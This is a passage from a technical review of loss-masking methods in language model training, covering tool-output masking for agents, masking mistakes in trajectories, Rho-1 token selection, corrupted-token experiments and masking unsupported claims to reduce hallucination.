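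They compiled 10,802 trajectories in this way: 3,369 from search agents, 4,368 from software engineering agents and 3,065 from database agents. The contexts ranged from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. For software tasks, the evidence consisted of the files changed in the correct fix and other files the agent had inspected. For database tasks, it was the full contents of every table the agent had queried.

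The trained model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. MRCR tests whether a model can pick out the right earlier item in a long conversation, and GraphWalks tests whether it can follow connections through a network described in a long text.

| Model | MRCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before training | 50.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, after training | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model | 67.5 | 76.6 |

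Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics held steady or rose slightly, while the score on IFEval fell by about half a point.

These gains are large, but they reflect the whole remedy and don't isolate the effect of the mask. The remedy still masks tool outputs, because the loss covers only the final reasoning and answer, but the model can no longer rely on intermediate steps and has to draw on the documents. The training also added new reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. For the search and database questions, Su and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer. For the software tasks, where DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded only about 10% of the time, they showed it the correct fix and asked for reasoning that led there. Practice on long inputs and help from a better model could each account for part of the improvement. Ordinary masked fine-tuning on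 the same trajectories would be the natural comparison for testing the blind-spot argument.

A less drastic approach, used in *R-Search* (2025), is to have the model write out the evidence it takes from the retrieved documents. The mask covers the documents but not this evidence, so training directly rewards or discourages the model's choice of facts.

### Training agents to predict tool outputs

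Developers can also train a model on tool outputs instead of masking them. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) did this during fine-tuning and then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. They argue that a model has to learn what a command does to predict what it will print.

Their loss gives the agent's tokens a weight of 1 and the tool outputs a weight of λ, then divides by the total weight:

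L = −[Σ log p(agent tokens) + λ · Σ log p(output tokens)] / (number of agent tokens + λ · number of output tokens)

Setting λ to 0 gives the standard mask, and the main experiments set it to 1. The task description stays masked in both cases. The data were 50,000 trajectories of DeepSeek-V3.2 working at a command line, and tool outputs made up about 45% of the tokens. In the main comparison, the reinforcement learning stage applied no loss to tool outputs for either model.

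The main benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each model tried each task 16 times. Pass@1 is the average percentage of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@16 is the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and measure | Fine-tuned, outputs masked | Fine-tuned, outputs unmasked | After RL, outputs masked in fine-tuning | After RL, outputs unmasked in fine-tuning |
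|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, pass@16 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

Unmasking the outputs made little difference to the 4B model until reinforcement learning, after which its pass@1 was 1.6 points higher. The 8B model became slightly worse at solving a task on the first try, but it solved 24 tasks at least once, compared with 21 for the masked version. The 1.6-point gain is nearly three times its standard error, and the 3.4-point gain at pass@16 is about twice its standard error. These standard errors only account for chance differences between attempts at the same tasks, not for variation from training the models again.

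On aider-polyglot, a set of 225 code-editing tasks unlike those used in training, pass@1 after reinforcement learning rose from 9.7 to 13.9 for the 4B model and from 12.7 to 14.2 for the 8B model. A model that routinely invented tool outputs would be unlikely to improve on such tasks, so these results suggest that training on tool outputs did not teach the models to do so routinely.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a model's knowledge of its tools after fine-tuning with the standard mask, and found that it predicted terminal outputs worse than the base model did. Chatterjee and colleagues saw a similar side effect in chat models, where masked training lowered the probability the models assigned to the prompts.

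The gradients help to explain the decline. At the start of training, the gradients from the agent's tokens and the tool outputs pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Within 10 to 20 steps, the similarity fell to about zero, so learning to write better commands no longer improved the model's predictions of tool outputs. By the end of masked training, the gradient from the outputs was about 41 times as large as the gradient from the agent's tokens, whereas it was half as large when the model trained on both.

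The unmasked models kept more variety in the later parts of their commands, such as file paths and options, which may be why they did better over repeated attempts. Randomness alone was not enough, since the masked 8B model solved no more tasks when its sampling temperature was raised to match. Training first on outputs alone and then on actions alone, rather than on both at once, did no better than the standard mask, with a pass@16 of 16.9 for the 4B model and 23.6 for the 8B model. In the 8B model, increasing the weight λ raised pass@8 but lowered pass@1.

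Zhang and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, because the two groups removed the mask from different losses. In *Search-R1*, removing it from the reinforcement learning loss made retrieved passages more or less likely depending on the reward. Zhang and colleagues instead used plain next-token prediction, in which the actual output is always the right target, before reinforcement learning began. Next-token prediction can also be used during reinforcement learning if it has its own loss. ECHO, for example, adds such a loss on tool outputs with a weight of 0.05. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding ECHO after standard masked fine-tuning raised the 8B model's pass@16 from 23.6 to 25.8 but lowered its pass@1 from 12.3 to 9.6.

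*Antares* (2026), a report on models that locate security vulnerabilities in code, addresses the same problem. It says that standard fine-tuning doesn't directly train models to represent tool outputs, and that this is a particular difficulty for smaller models. The developers considered training the models to predict raw tool outputs, as in ECHO, but wanted to avoid fitting details specific to one code repository. They instead added a training objective that gives outputs with similar functions similar internal representations.

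### Mistakes the model reads but does not copy

Even a successful trajectory usually contains some failed steps. Deleting them would remove the context for later steps, so in the example the agent would list the files for no apparent reason. Masking only the failed step keeps that context and trains the model on the recovery.

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this to about 18,000 trajectories in which a large coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, tried to fix bugs in software projects. In one typical mistake, the model asked to view lines 345 to 381 of a file with only 380 lines. Tao and colleagues used text patterns to find error messages in the tool outputs, then masked the agent's step that had caused each one. They did not mask steps whose errors came from reproducing a bug or running tests, where the agent often needs to see the error.

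They measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The mask raised the share of issues resolved from 40.2% to 42.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Those runs also trained on short trajectories before long ones. Without that ordering, the mask added 2.4 and 3.0 points. Two points is ten issues, so any one of these differences could be chance, but the models scored higher with the mask in all four comparisons.

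Error messages identify only some mistakes. An agent can edit the wrong lines, or write a fix that runs but doesn't work, without triggering an error. In about 4,000 of the trajectories, the agent found the right file but did not produce a complete fix. Adding these trajectories to the training data raised the 8B model's score from 41.0% to 42.2%, so their useful steps evidently helped more than any unmasked mistakes hurt.

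Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, tested the value of including mistakes in training data separately from the value of masking them. They trained small models to analyze satellite data by writing code, using 12 tasks with 100 trajectories each, and tested them on 176 other tasks. They trained one version on error-free trajectories and two on successful trajectories that included mistakes and recoveries. For one of those two, they masked the steps that caused errors.

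| Training data | 4B accuracy | 4B error rate | 8B accuracy | 8B error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 45.8 | 19.3 | 53.1 |
| Error-free | 33.5 | 57.4 | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| Mistakes, unmasked | 37.5 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 23.7 |
| Mistakes, masked | 41.5 | 31.6 | 46.6 | 18.0 |

The error rate is the percentage of the agent's turns that caused an error. Training only on perfect trajectories raised it, presumably because the models had no practice at recovering and repeated their failures. Including mistakes helped a great deal, even when the model trained on them. Masking the mistakes then raised accuracy by another 4.0 points (seven tasks) for the 4B model and 1.7 points (three tasks) for the 8B model. It also lowered both models' error rates by more than five points, which is better evidence that the mask reduces copying of mistakes. The comparison with error-free data is harder to interpret,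 because people had checked the code in those trajectories and another model had written the reasoning afterward.

The same idea applies to reasoning without tools. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to answer a math problem, judge the answer and revise it if necessary. When the first answer was wrong, they masked it and trained only on the critique and the revision. They also placed an end marker after any critique that confirmed the answer, so the model would learn to stop there. Without the mask on wrong answers, Qwen2.5-3B scored lower on all the benchmarks in that comparison.

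Even with the mask, fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average over eight benchmarks from 34.05 to 26.53. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.75. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues trained on the whole response, including wrong first answers. Including wrong answers is less risky here than in fine-tuning because the reward can make them less likely, whereas fine-tuning treats every unmasked token as correct.

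Mistakes are easier to detect when the developer creates them. *Searching Videos as Trees* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used generated trajectories in which an agent looks for a short event in a long video and sometimes deliberately enters the wrong segment. Because the generating program inserted the wrong moves, it could also mask exactly those moves and leave the model to train on the ones that led back. The final agent, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, backtracked in about 60% of its searches. There was no version trained without the mask, so we don't know how much the mask contributed to the backtracking.

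### When masking mistakes is unnecessary

Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) pretrained models on synthetic grade-school math problems whose solutions contained errors followed by corrections. It compared ordinary training with training that masked the incorrect tokens, and found the mask generally unnecessary, even when half of the solution steps contained an error.

A model can train on frequent mistakes without repeating them. Suppose half of the steps in the training data begin with an error, and the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong options. A model that has learned these frequencies gives each wrong option a probability of 5% and the right one 50%. If it always picks the most likely option, it always picks the right one.

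Mistakes in real trajectories may be less evenly spread. Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-480B often made the same kinds of malformed tool call. If one particular mistake is the most common next step in some situation, a model trained without a mask will learn to give it the highest probability. An experiment could test whether this explains the conflicting results by varying how often the same error recurs while keeping the total number of errors fixed.

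The amount and type of training may also matter. Pretraining on synthetic problems can supply a very large number of errors with clear corrections, which gives the model many chances to learn how the two differ. Ouyang and colleagues had only 1,200 trajectories from 12 tasks, and a model can more easily memorize particular mistakes from a small dataset. An error in a math solution also does little harm if the model corrects it immediately, whereas a failed command uses up one of an agent's limited turns and can change the files it is working with.

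The disagreement is also fairly small in practice. Masking mistakes added 1.7 to 4.0 points in the agent experiments, and the models Ouyang and colleagues trained without masking still beat those trained on error-free data. The evidence for keeping mistakes and their corrections in the training text is stronger than the evidence that developers must mask the mistakes.

### Failures that stay in the context

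Masking mistakes stops fine-tuning from encouraging them but doesn't directly make them less likely. After masked fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues' 4B model still caused an error in 31.6% of its turns. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct final answers reduced this to 10.3%. Their full method, which also subtracted points for each error in a successful attempt and gave partial credit for progress in failed ones, reduced it to 6.1%.

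The full method included another kind of mask. Reinforcement learning normally gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so training on a better-than-average attempt reinforces its mistakes too. In attempts that reached the right answer, Ouyang and colleagues set positive advantages on error turns and negative advantages on recovery turns to zero. Without this rule, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 63.1% and the error rate rose from 6.1% to 7.7%.

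When an agent's tool call fails, the call and its error message stay in its context for the rest of the task. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) measures the fraction of an agent's history that consists of failed actions and the resulting feedback. It proposes preventing avoidable failures with reinforcement learning that favors trajectories with a higher share of valid tool calls. The method calculates the advantage for valid calls separately from the advantage for completing the task, then combines them. Adding the valid-call signal directly to the reward increased the fraction of the history taken up by failures in three of the settings tested.

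## Selecting tokens by their loss, and a test on corrupted text

Developers of chat models and agents can often decide which tokens to mask using labels that show who or what wrote them. Pretraining text has no such labels. A web page about geometry may mix a good proof with a timestamp and a reader's username, and nobody can sort billions of tokens by hand. Selective token training gives every token a score, usually with the help of a second model, and computes the loss only on the highest-scoring tokens. Lin, Gou and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (2024) and called the resulting models Rho-1.

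### Scoring tokens by excess loss

Lin and colleagues first tracked how the loss on individual tokens changes during ordinary training. They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. Many of the tokens whose loss kept fluctuating came from messy text, such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references.

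Their method has three steps. They train a reference model on a small, clean corpus, which for mathematics was 0.5 billion tokens of synthetic and hand-picked material. They then run the reference model over the large corpus and record its loss on every token. Finally, they train the main model on the large corpus and compute, for each token,

excess loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss

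The software ranks the tokens in each batch by this score and sets the loss mask to 1 for the top share and 0 for the rest. The top share was 60% for TinyLlama and 70% for the larger Mistral-7B.

Suppose a web page contains the text "A 6 by 7 rectangle has an area of 42. Posted by kx93", and each word is one token. The losses below are invented.

| Token | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss | Mask if the top third counts |
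|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of", after "area" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| "kx93" | 9.0 | 9.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| "42" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The current model already predicts "of" well, so it has little left to learn from that token. Neither model can predict the username. The reference model predicts "42" much better than the current model, which suggests that the current model could learn to predict it too. A rule that chose the tokens with the highest current loss would have ranked the username first.

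The mask changes during training. Once the current model's loss on "42" has fallen to about 0.5, the token's excess loss is near zero and other tokens are selected instead. However, the share of tokens selected is fixed, so it may still include some from which the model can learn little. In this example, selecting the top two thirds would include "of".

### The original results

Lin and colleagues compared Rho-1 with models that continued pretraining on the same 15 billion tokens using the full loss. The table gives average accuracy on nine mathematics tests.

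| Base model | Before | Full loss | Rho-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The scores are low by current standards, but the differences are large for a change that only affects which predictions count toward the loss. The 7-billion-parameter Rho-1 scored close to DeepSeekMath-7B, which had trained on 500 billion tokens.

The advantage shrank after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on 69,000 worked solutions that use tools, then tested them on seven benchmarks. Rho-1 led by 6.2 points at the smaller size and 2.7 at the larger one, compared with 16.5 and 10.4 before fine-tuning. The two sets of tests were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, fine-tuning may also teach part of what Rho-1 gained in pretraining, such as how to lay out a solution.

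In a test on general text, TinyLlama was pretrained further on 80 billion tokens, and token selection raised its average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points. The reference corpus included Tulu-v2 and OpenHermes-2.5, two collections of requests and answers, so the mask favored tokens that a model trained on such data predicts well.

### What the reference corpus teaches

A high excess loss means that the reference model predicts a token better than the current model. The score therefore carries information about the reference corpus to the main model, which never trains on that corpus directly. If the reference model had trained on legal contracts, its loss on "42" might be 3.1 instead of 0.5. The excess loss would then be −0.1, and the mask would exclude "42", the answer to the multiplication.

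Lin and colleagues also trained a reference model on OpenWebMath itself, with no cleaner data, and used its loss and uncertainty to decide which OpenWebMath tokens to keep. The best version raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 21.5 to 24.8. The Rho-1 model whose reference had trained on the curated corpus averaged 44.1 on the same tests. The rules for scoring tokens differed somewhat, but most of the original gain seems to come from the curated data and much less from filtering out noise.

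This makes the comparison with full-loss training less fair than it looks, because the full-loss models got no information from the curated corpus. A developer who has such a corpus could also train on it directly. The same concern applies to Lin and colleagues' report that loss on MetaMath, a set of synthetic mathematics problems, fell faster for Rho-1 than for the full-loss model, because the reference model was trained partly on MetaMath.

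The reference model's ability matters as well as its training data. When TinyLlama was the reference for the much larger Llama-2-7B, selection raised the average score on the mathematics tests only from 43.5 to 44.4. A small reference model has a high loss on many tokens that a larger model could learn, so their excess loss is low and the mask may exclude them.

Rare facts pose a similar problem. Suppose a page gives the birth year of an obscure mathematician. If neither model can predict the year, both will have a high loss on it, just as they do on the username. Excess loss can't distinguish a rare fact from noise, so a model trained this way may learn fewer such facts, which the nine mathematics tests would hardly show.

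Lin and colleagues found that the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly during training, which can also happen with prompt masking and tool-output masking. They saw no harm from this and argued that the unselected tokens hurt performance, because accuracy was higher at checkpoints where the loss on them was higher. This is weak evidence because the checkpoints came from successive points in training, and accuracy would have risen over that time whether or not the rising loss contributed.

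They also suggest training a reference model on helpful, truthful and harmless text, so that pretraining itself would produce an aligned model, but they did not test this. A mask based on such a reference model would probably exclude much harmful text, but it would also exclude harmless text of kinds that the reference corpus lacks. Later work such as *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) scores tokens for safety directly.

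### Later pretraining experiments

Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training*, partly reproduced the mathematics result. They trained TinyLlama on OpenWebMath with half of the tokens masked, again using a reference model trained on curated mathematics. The average on nine tests was 27.3, compared with 17.8 for ordinary training. Scores rose on eight tests and fell on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The average gain of 9.5 points is large, though smaller than the 16.5 points in Lin and colleagues' result.

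Chai and colleagues mainly wanted to make training faster. Masking 40% of TinyLlama's tokens saves very little time, because gradient from the tokens counted in the loss still flows back through the masked ones. They estimate that masking reduces computation in only the last of the model's 22 layers. That saves 40% / 22, or 1.8%, of the backward computation, which is about 1.2% of total training time. Their system therefore also blocks the gradient that reaches masked tokens through attention, but keeps those tokens as context. This cut training time by 18% to 35% when half of the tokens were masked.

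Their change also removes the main way a model can learn to process masked text. Yet the training loss followed about the same course as with an ordinary loss mask, so losing that way of learning seems to have done the model little harm on this corpus. This may not hold for text that the model needs to understand, such as a user's request.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) report the closest thing to a failed replication of Rho-1 in *ESLM*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on general text and compared several ways of selecting data. Rho-1 averaged 0.3853 accuracy on nine benchmarks, and ordinary training averaged 0.3852. However, the reference model was an ordinary GPT-2 checkpoint that had not trained on a clean corpus, so this was not a close test of the original method. The result fits the view that excess loss helps mainly when the reference corpus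 adds information.

Bal and colleagues' own method needs no reference model. It drops the examples and tokens that the current model finds easiest and trains on the rest, which would include the username. Its two versions averaged 0.3935 and 0.3904. The larger of the two gains over ordinary training is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Ordinary training took 5.3 hours to reach the same loss that their method reached in 9.9 to 11.7 hours, although their method was nearly twice as fast as Rho-1.

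### Token selection in fine-tuning

Several groups have applied token selection to fine-tuning, where the examples are usually cleaner than web pages but still contain errors and filler. *ssToken* (2025) describes how to use excess loss in fine-tuning by training a reference model further on high-quality data for the task, and calls for more practical and flexible methods. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) argues that a noise-free dataset is hard to obtain in fine-tuning because the base model is often already good. Its method instead combines three scores, including one for attention and one for relevance.

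*Winning the Pruning Gamble* (2025) selects whole examples as well as tokens. It masks tokens only in examples where the model seems to be confidently wrong, and keeps every token in examples that the method classifies as hard but reliable. It scores each token by its perplexity, averaged with that of neighboring tokens, so that a single surprising word doesn't determine whether a token is masked.

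Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, compared several of these methods on the same data. They fine-tuned three models on 40,000 examples from MetaMath and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on four tests of other abilities, averaging the results over three runs. Token Cleaning, one of the methods, also scores tokens by the gap between two models' losses.

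| Model and measure | Before | Full loss | Random tokens | Rho-1 | Token Cleaning | ssToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.6 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, other abilities | 45.5 | 40.8 | 45.3 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH | 4.3 | 22.9 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, other abilities | 50.3 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 49.7 |
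| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH | 40.1 | 49.4 | 45.8 | 47.3 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, other abilities | 60.5 | 60.3 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 58.9 | 58.8 |

All three methods beat random selection on MATH, so the scores identify useful tokens, but none clearly beat the full loss. Their main benefit was that Llama and Gemma kept more of their other abilities. For Llama, random selection preserved those abilities just as well, which suggests that training on fewer tokens was enough to preserve them. For Qwen, selection helped with neither MATH nor the other abilities.

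The large gains from 2024 may be absent because there was little to filter out. Lin and colleagues included MetaMath in their clean reference data, so these models were already training on the kind of text that Rho-1's mask is meant to select. Wu and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which scored higher than the three others on both measures for every model. It jointly chooses which prompt tokens to keep and which response tokens to train on, because a model learns less from training on "x² = 9" if the prompt no longer contains "x = 3".

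Training on a poorly chosen subset of tokens can give worse results than training on all of them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on code and computed the loss on only half of the response tokens. An average of coding and general scores was 56.2 with the half that their method rated highest, 48.8 with a random half and 42.6 with the lowest-rated half, compared with 52.0 when they trained on all the tokens.

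### Corrupting one role at a time

Excess loss scores a token only as a target. In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues published an experiment that tests the target and context roles separately. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus with wrong ones and controlled whether each wrong token appeared as a target, as context or as both.

Take the sentence "She poured the coffee into a mug", and suppose that "concrete" replaces "coffee".

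| Condition | Target after "She poured the" | Word that later predictions read |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | coffee | coffee |
| Corrupted targets only | concrete | coffee |
| Corrupted context only | coffee | concrete |
| Both corrupted | concrete | concrete |

The researchers used two kinds of replacements. They drew random ones from the whole vocabulary, so "coffee" might become "gradient". For predictable ones, they used a small language model to rank possible next words given the preceding text, then picked from those ranked 10th to 50th. These words are wrong but plausible, like "concrete". A GPT-2 model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on the predictable replacements and 17.4 on the random ones.

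Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) from scratch on 9 billion tokens under each condition, then measured its loss on clean text it had not seen. The damage from a type of corruption is the increase in this loss compared with training on clean text.

Random and predictable replacements did similar damage when they served as both context and targets. Predictable replacements did less damage than random ones when they served only as targets, as their lower loss would suggest, but more when they served only as context. Across 19,531 passages of test text, the model with corrupted context did worse than the model with corrupted targets on 95.1% of passages when the replacements were predictable, but better on 99.6% when they were random.

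The reversal also appeared in SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in Qwen3 models that continued pretraining on corrupted text. At a 10% corruption rate, predictable replacements did 0.06 to 0.09 less damage than random ones as targets and 0.04 to 0.07 more as context. At 3%, the differences shrank to 0.03 and 0.01. Yuan and colleagues repeated two settings with three random seeds each, and the reversal appeared every time.

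### Why plausible errors are worse as context

A wrong word can fit the text before it, the text after it, both or neither. In "She poured the … into a mug", "juice" fits the text on both sides, while "concrete" fits only the text before it. Yuan and colleagues built four sets of replacements that varied the two kinds of fit separately. All four sets replaced words at the same 102 million positions and used words of similar frequency.

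Corrupted targets did less damage when the word fitted the preceding text better, and the reduction was about the same whether or not the word also fitted what followed. With corrupted context, a better fit with the preceding text slightly reduced the damage if the word also fitted what followed, but increased it if the word did not.

One possible explanation is that a model can learn to ignore a word that is obviously out of place. After "She poured the gradient", it can predict "into a mug" from the other words without having to change how it uses ordinary words. But nothing in "She poured the concrete" reveals an error. When a model is trained on many plausible words followed by text that doesn't match them, it may learn to rely less on plausible words in general, which would make its predictions on clean text worse. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

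The same problem could arise with text written by language models, which choose each word to fit what came before. Yuan and colleagues replaced stretches of 32 tokens with a model's continuation and then returned to the original human text. When the model always picked its most likely token, the average loss on its text was 1.2, but the loss on the first human token afterward rose by 9.6. Random tokens had a loss of 13.6 and raised the loss on the next human token by only 6.4.

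In training, generated stretches did less damage than random tokens when used as targets, but more when used as context. Their total damage in ordinary training was still lower. For GPT-2, random tokens raised the final loss by 0.025 to 0.028, while generated text raised it by 0.009 or 0.018, depending on the sampling method. The abrupt return from generated to human text is also artificial, because a document written entirely by a model has no such break. This part of the study therefore gives little reason to expect generated documents to be worse than noisy ones.

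### Masking or flagging known errors

Yuan and colleagues then compared two ways a developer could handle errors whose positions are known exactly. They used predictable replacements as both inputs and targets. The loss mask excluded a replacement such as "concrete" as a target, while the reliability flag kept it as a target and marked it as unreliable in the input.

The flag adds a small learned vector to the token's input representation, with one vector for reliable tokens and another for unreliable ones. Because the model predicts "concrete" before reading it, the flag on "concrete" can affect only later predictions. During testing on clean text, every token had the reliable flag.

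The researchers measured how much of the damage each remedy recovered:

damage recovered = (loss after corrupted training − loss with the remedy) / (loss after corrupted training − loss after clean training)

For example, if clean training gave a loss of 3.00 and corrupted training gave 3.10, a remedy that lowered the loss to 3.06 would have recovered 40% of the damage. A negative value means the model did worse with the remedy than without it.

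| Remedy | GPT-2-large | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss mask on the wrong tokens | −13% | −0.3% |
| Reliability flag on the wrong tokens | 39% | 41% |

On GPT-2, the mask improved predictions on 17% of test passages, while the flag improved them on 97%. Placing the same number of flags at random positions recovered −1%, so the benefit came from marking which tokens were wrong. This fits the explanation that the damage occurs because the model can't tell good context from bad.

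Apart from the context role, the mask had the disadvantage of removing about a tenth of all targets, and a model with fewer targets may learn less even from clean text. Masking the same number of tokens in a clean corpus would show how much of the −13% this explains. Yuan and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison, so the difference between −13% and −0.3% may be due to chance variation between runs, but the gap between the mask and the flag is much larger and appeared in both models.

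They tested the remedies only on predictable replacements. A mask might work better on random ones, because a larger share of the harm from those came from training on them as targets. Much of the noise that Lin and colleagues describe, such as gibberish and timestamps, is closer to random replacements. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Rho-1's results in mathematics. Those results also seem to depend more on choosing relevant tokens than on removing errors.

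### What this means for token selection

A token's own loss is a poor measure of how much it harms later predictions as context. A filter that discards tokens with very high loss would catch "gradient" and probably keep "concrete", although "concrete" does more harm. Excess loss might identify "concrete" better, since both models would give the word a fairly high loss and its score would be low. But Rho-1 would then mask the word, and Yuan and colleagues found that masking didn't help even when every wrong token was known. Better scores can't solve this problem if all a method can do is drop the token's own loss.

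Liu and colleagues include a token's effect on later predictions in its score, which raised the average for Gemma-3-4B from 54.7 to 56.2. But their method still masks only the token's own loss, so a harmful token remains in the context.

To change a token's role as context, a developer has to change the input, for example by correcting, removing or flagging the token. Yuan and colleagues did not test removal. Flagging requires reliable labels, which the team had only because they had created the errors themselves. Flagging with a detector that made mistakes would presumably undo less than 40% of the damage. Other researchers have similarly used marker tokens to flag hazardous text.

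These results leave open whether a loss mask can prevent harmful behavior. Yuan and colleagues measured the damage as an increase in loss on clean text, and did not count how often the trained models wrote wrong words. A developer who masks insults wants the model to write fewer of them, but may want it to keep learning from them as context so that it can recognize them. The mask could achieve this even if it reversed none of the increase in loss on clean text. The errors were also single words scattered evenly through the corpus, whereas toxic or hazardous material usually comes in whole passages, where one harmful sentence helps to predict the next.

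## Masking unverified statements to reduce hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or unsupported as fact. Fine-tuning may contribute to this, because the answers a model learns to imitate often contain claims it has no basis for making. For example, a news summary may include a detail that isn't in the article, or an answer may give a birthplace that the model never learned in pretraining. Training on such claims may teach the model to supply similar details even when it has no basis for them. One remedy is to check the claims in each answer and mask those that fail.

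Suppose an article reports that a council closed a bridge after inspectors found cracks. The article doesn't give the bridge's age, but the summary in the training data states an age anyway. For simplicity, treat each word as one token.

| Token | The | council | closed | the | 90-year-old | bridge | after | inspectors | found | cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article supports it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
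| Loss mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the mask, the model can lower its loss on "90-year-old" by memorizing this example or by giving more probability to ages that an article doesn't contain. The mask removes this pressure but doesn't directly train the model to leave the age out, because the model isn't trained to predict any word right after "closed the". A rewritten summary, "The council closed the bridge", would train it to write "bridge" there.

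### From dropping examples to masking words

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, examined 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write headlines from news text. They found that 35% contained facts missing from the text, such as the day ("Thursday") that Microsoft was releasing an upgrade. These headlines had an average total loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

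Loss truncation uses this difference. The model first trains on all the data, because losses early in training are a poor guide to which examples are bad. The software then tracks recent losses and drops the examples with the highest losses, which amounts to masking entire headlines. On Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto dropped 60% of the examples, so they probably dropped many accurate headlines too.

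People then rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. The average rating was 3.79 with loss truncation, 3.63 for human-written headlines and 3.51 for the best version of the ordinary model. However, the 3.79 came from headlines chosen from the most probable tenth of the model's outputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of truncation.

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) masked individual words instead. They used XSum, a dataset that treats the first sentence of a BBC article as a summary of the rest. Earlier research had found errors in about 75% of these summaries. Their checker predicts whether the article supports each grammatical link between two words. The loss mask is 0 for every word that has a link predicted to be unsupported. In the bridge example, the link between "90-year-old" and "bridge"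 would be unsupported, so this rule would mask "bridge" as well.

They trained a summarization model called BART on 50,000 examples in three ways. The table gives percentages.

| Training | Words the checker rejected | Sentences the checker rejected | Human ratings of "factual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 32.2 | 74.0 | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1 | 70.9 | 39.1 |
| Word mask | 23.7 | 61.4 | 46.5 |

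The human ratings are better evidence than the checker's scores, because the checker was also used to build the mask. But the ratings cover only 50 articles, and even with the mask, fewer than half were favorable. One reason may be that all three versions started from a BART model already trained on XSum, and masking doesn't undo what a model has already learned.

Loss truncation may have helped so little because high loss is a poor sign of unsupported facts in XSum. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports an average loss of 1.87 for unsupported names and other entities in XSum, slightly below the 1.93 for supported ones in the same summaries. In Cochrane, a medical dataset, the average was 2.45 for unsupported entities and 0.60 for supported ones. Truncation can find unsupported details only when the model assigns them low probability.

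### Masking sentences in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, can make false sentences in the preferred response more likely and true ones in the rejected response less likely. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, mask both. They sampled several responses to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used a checker to label every sentence, and paired the response with the highest share of correct sentences with the one with the lowest. Their loss for each pair is

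L = −log σ(β · [Σ r(correct sentences in the preferred response) − Σ r(false sentences in the rejected response)])

Here r is the log of the ratio between a sentence's probability under the model in training and its probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in r. The sums leave out false sentences in the preferred response and correct ones in the rejected response, but these sentences remain in the model's input.

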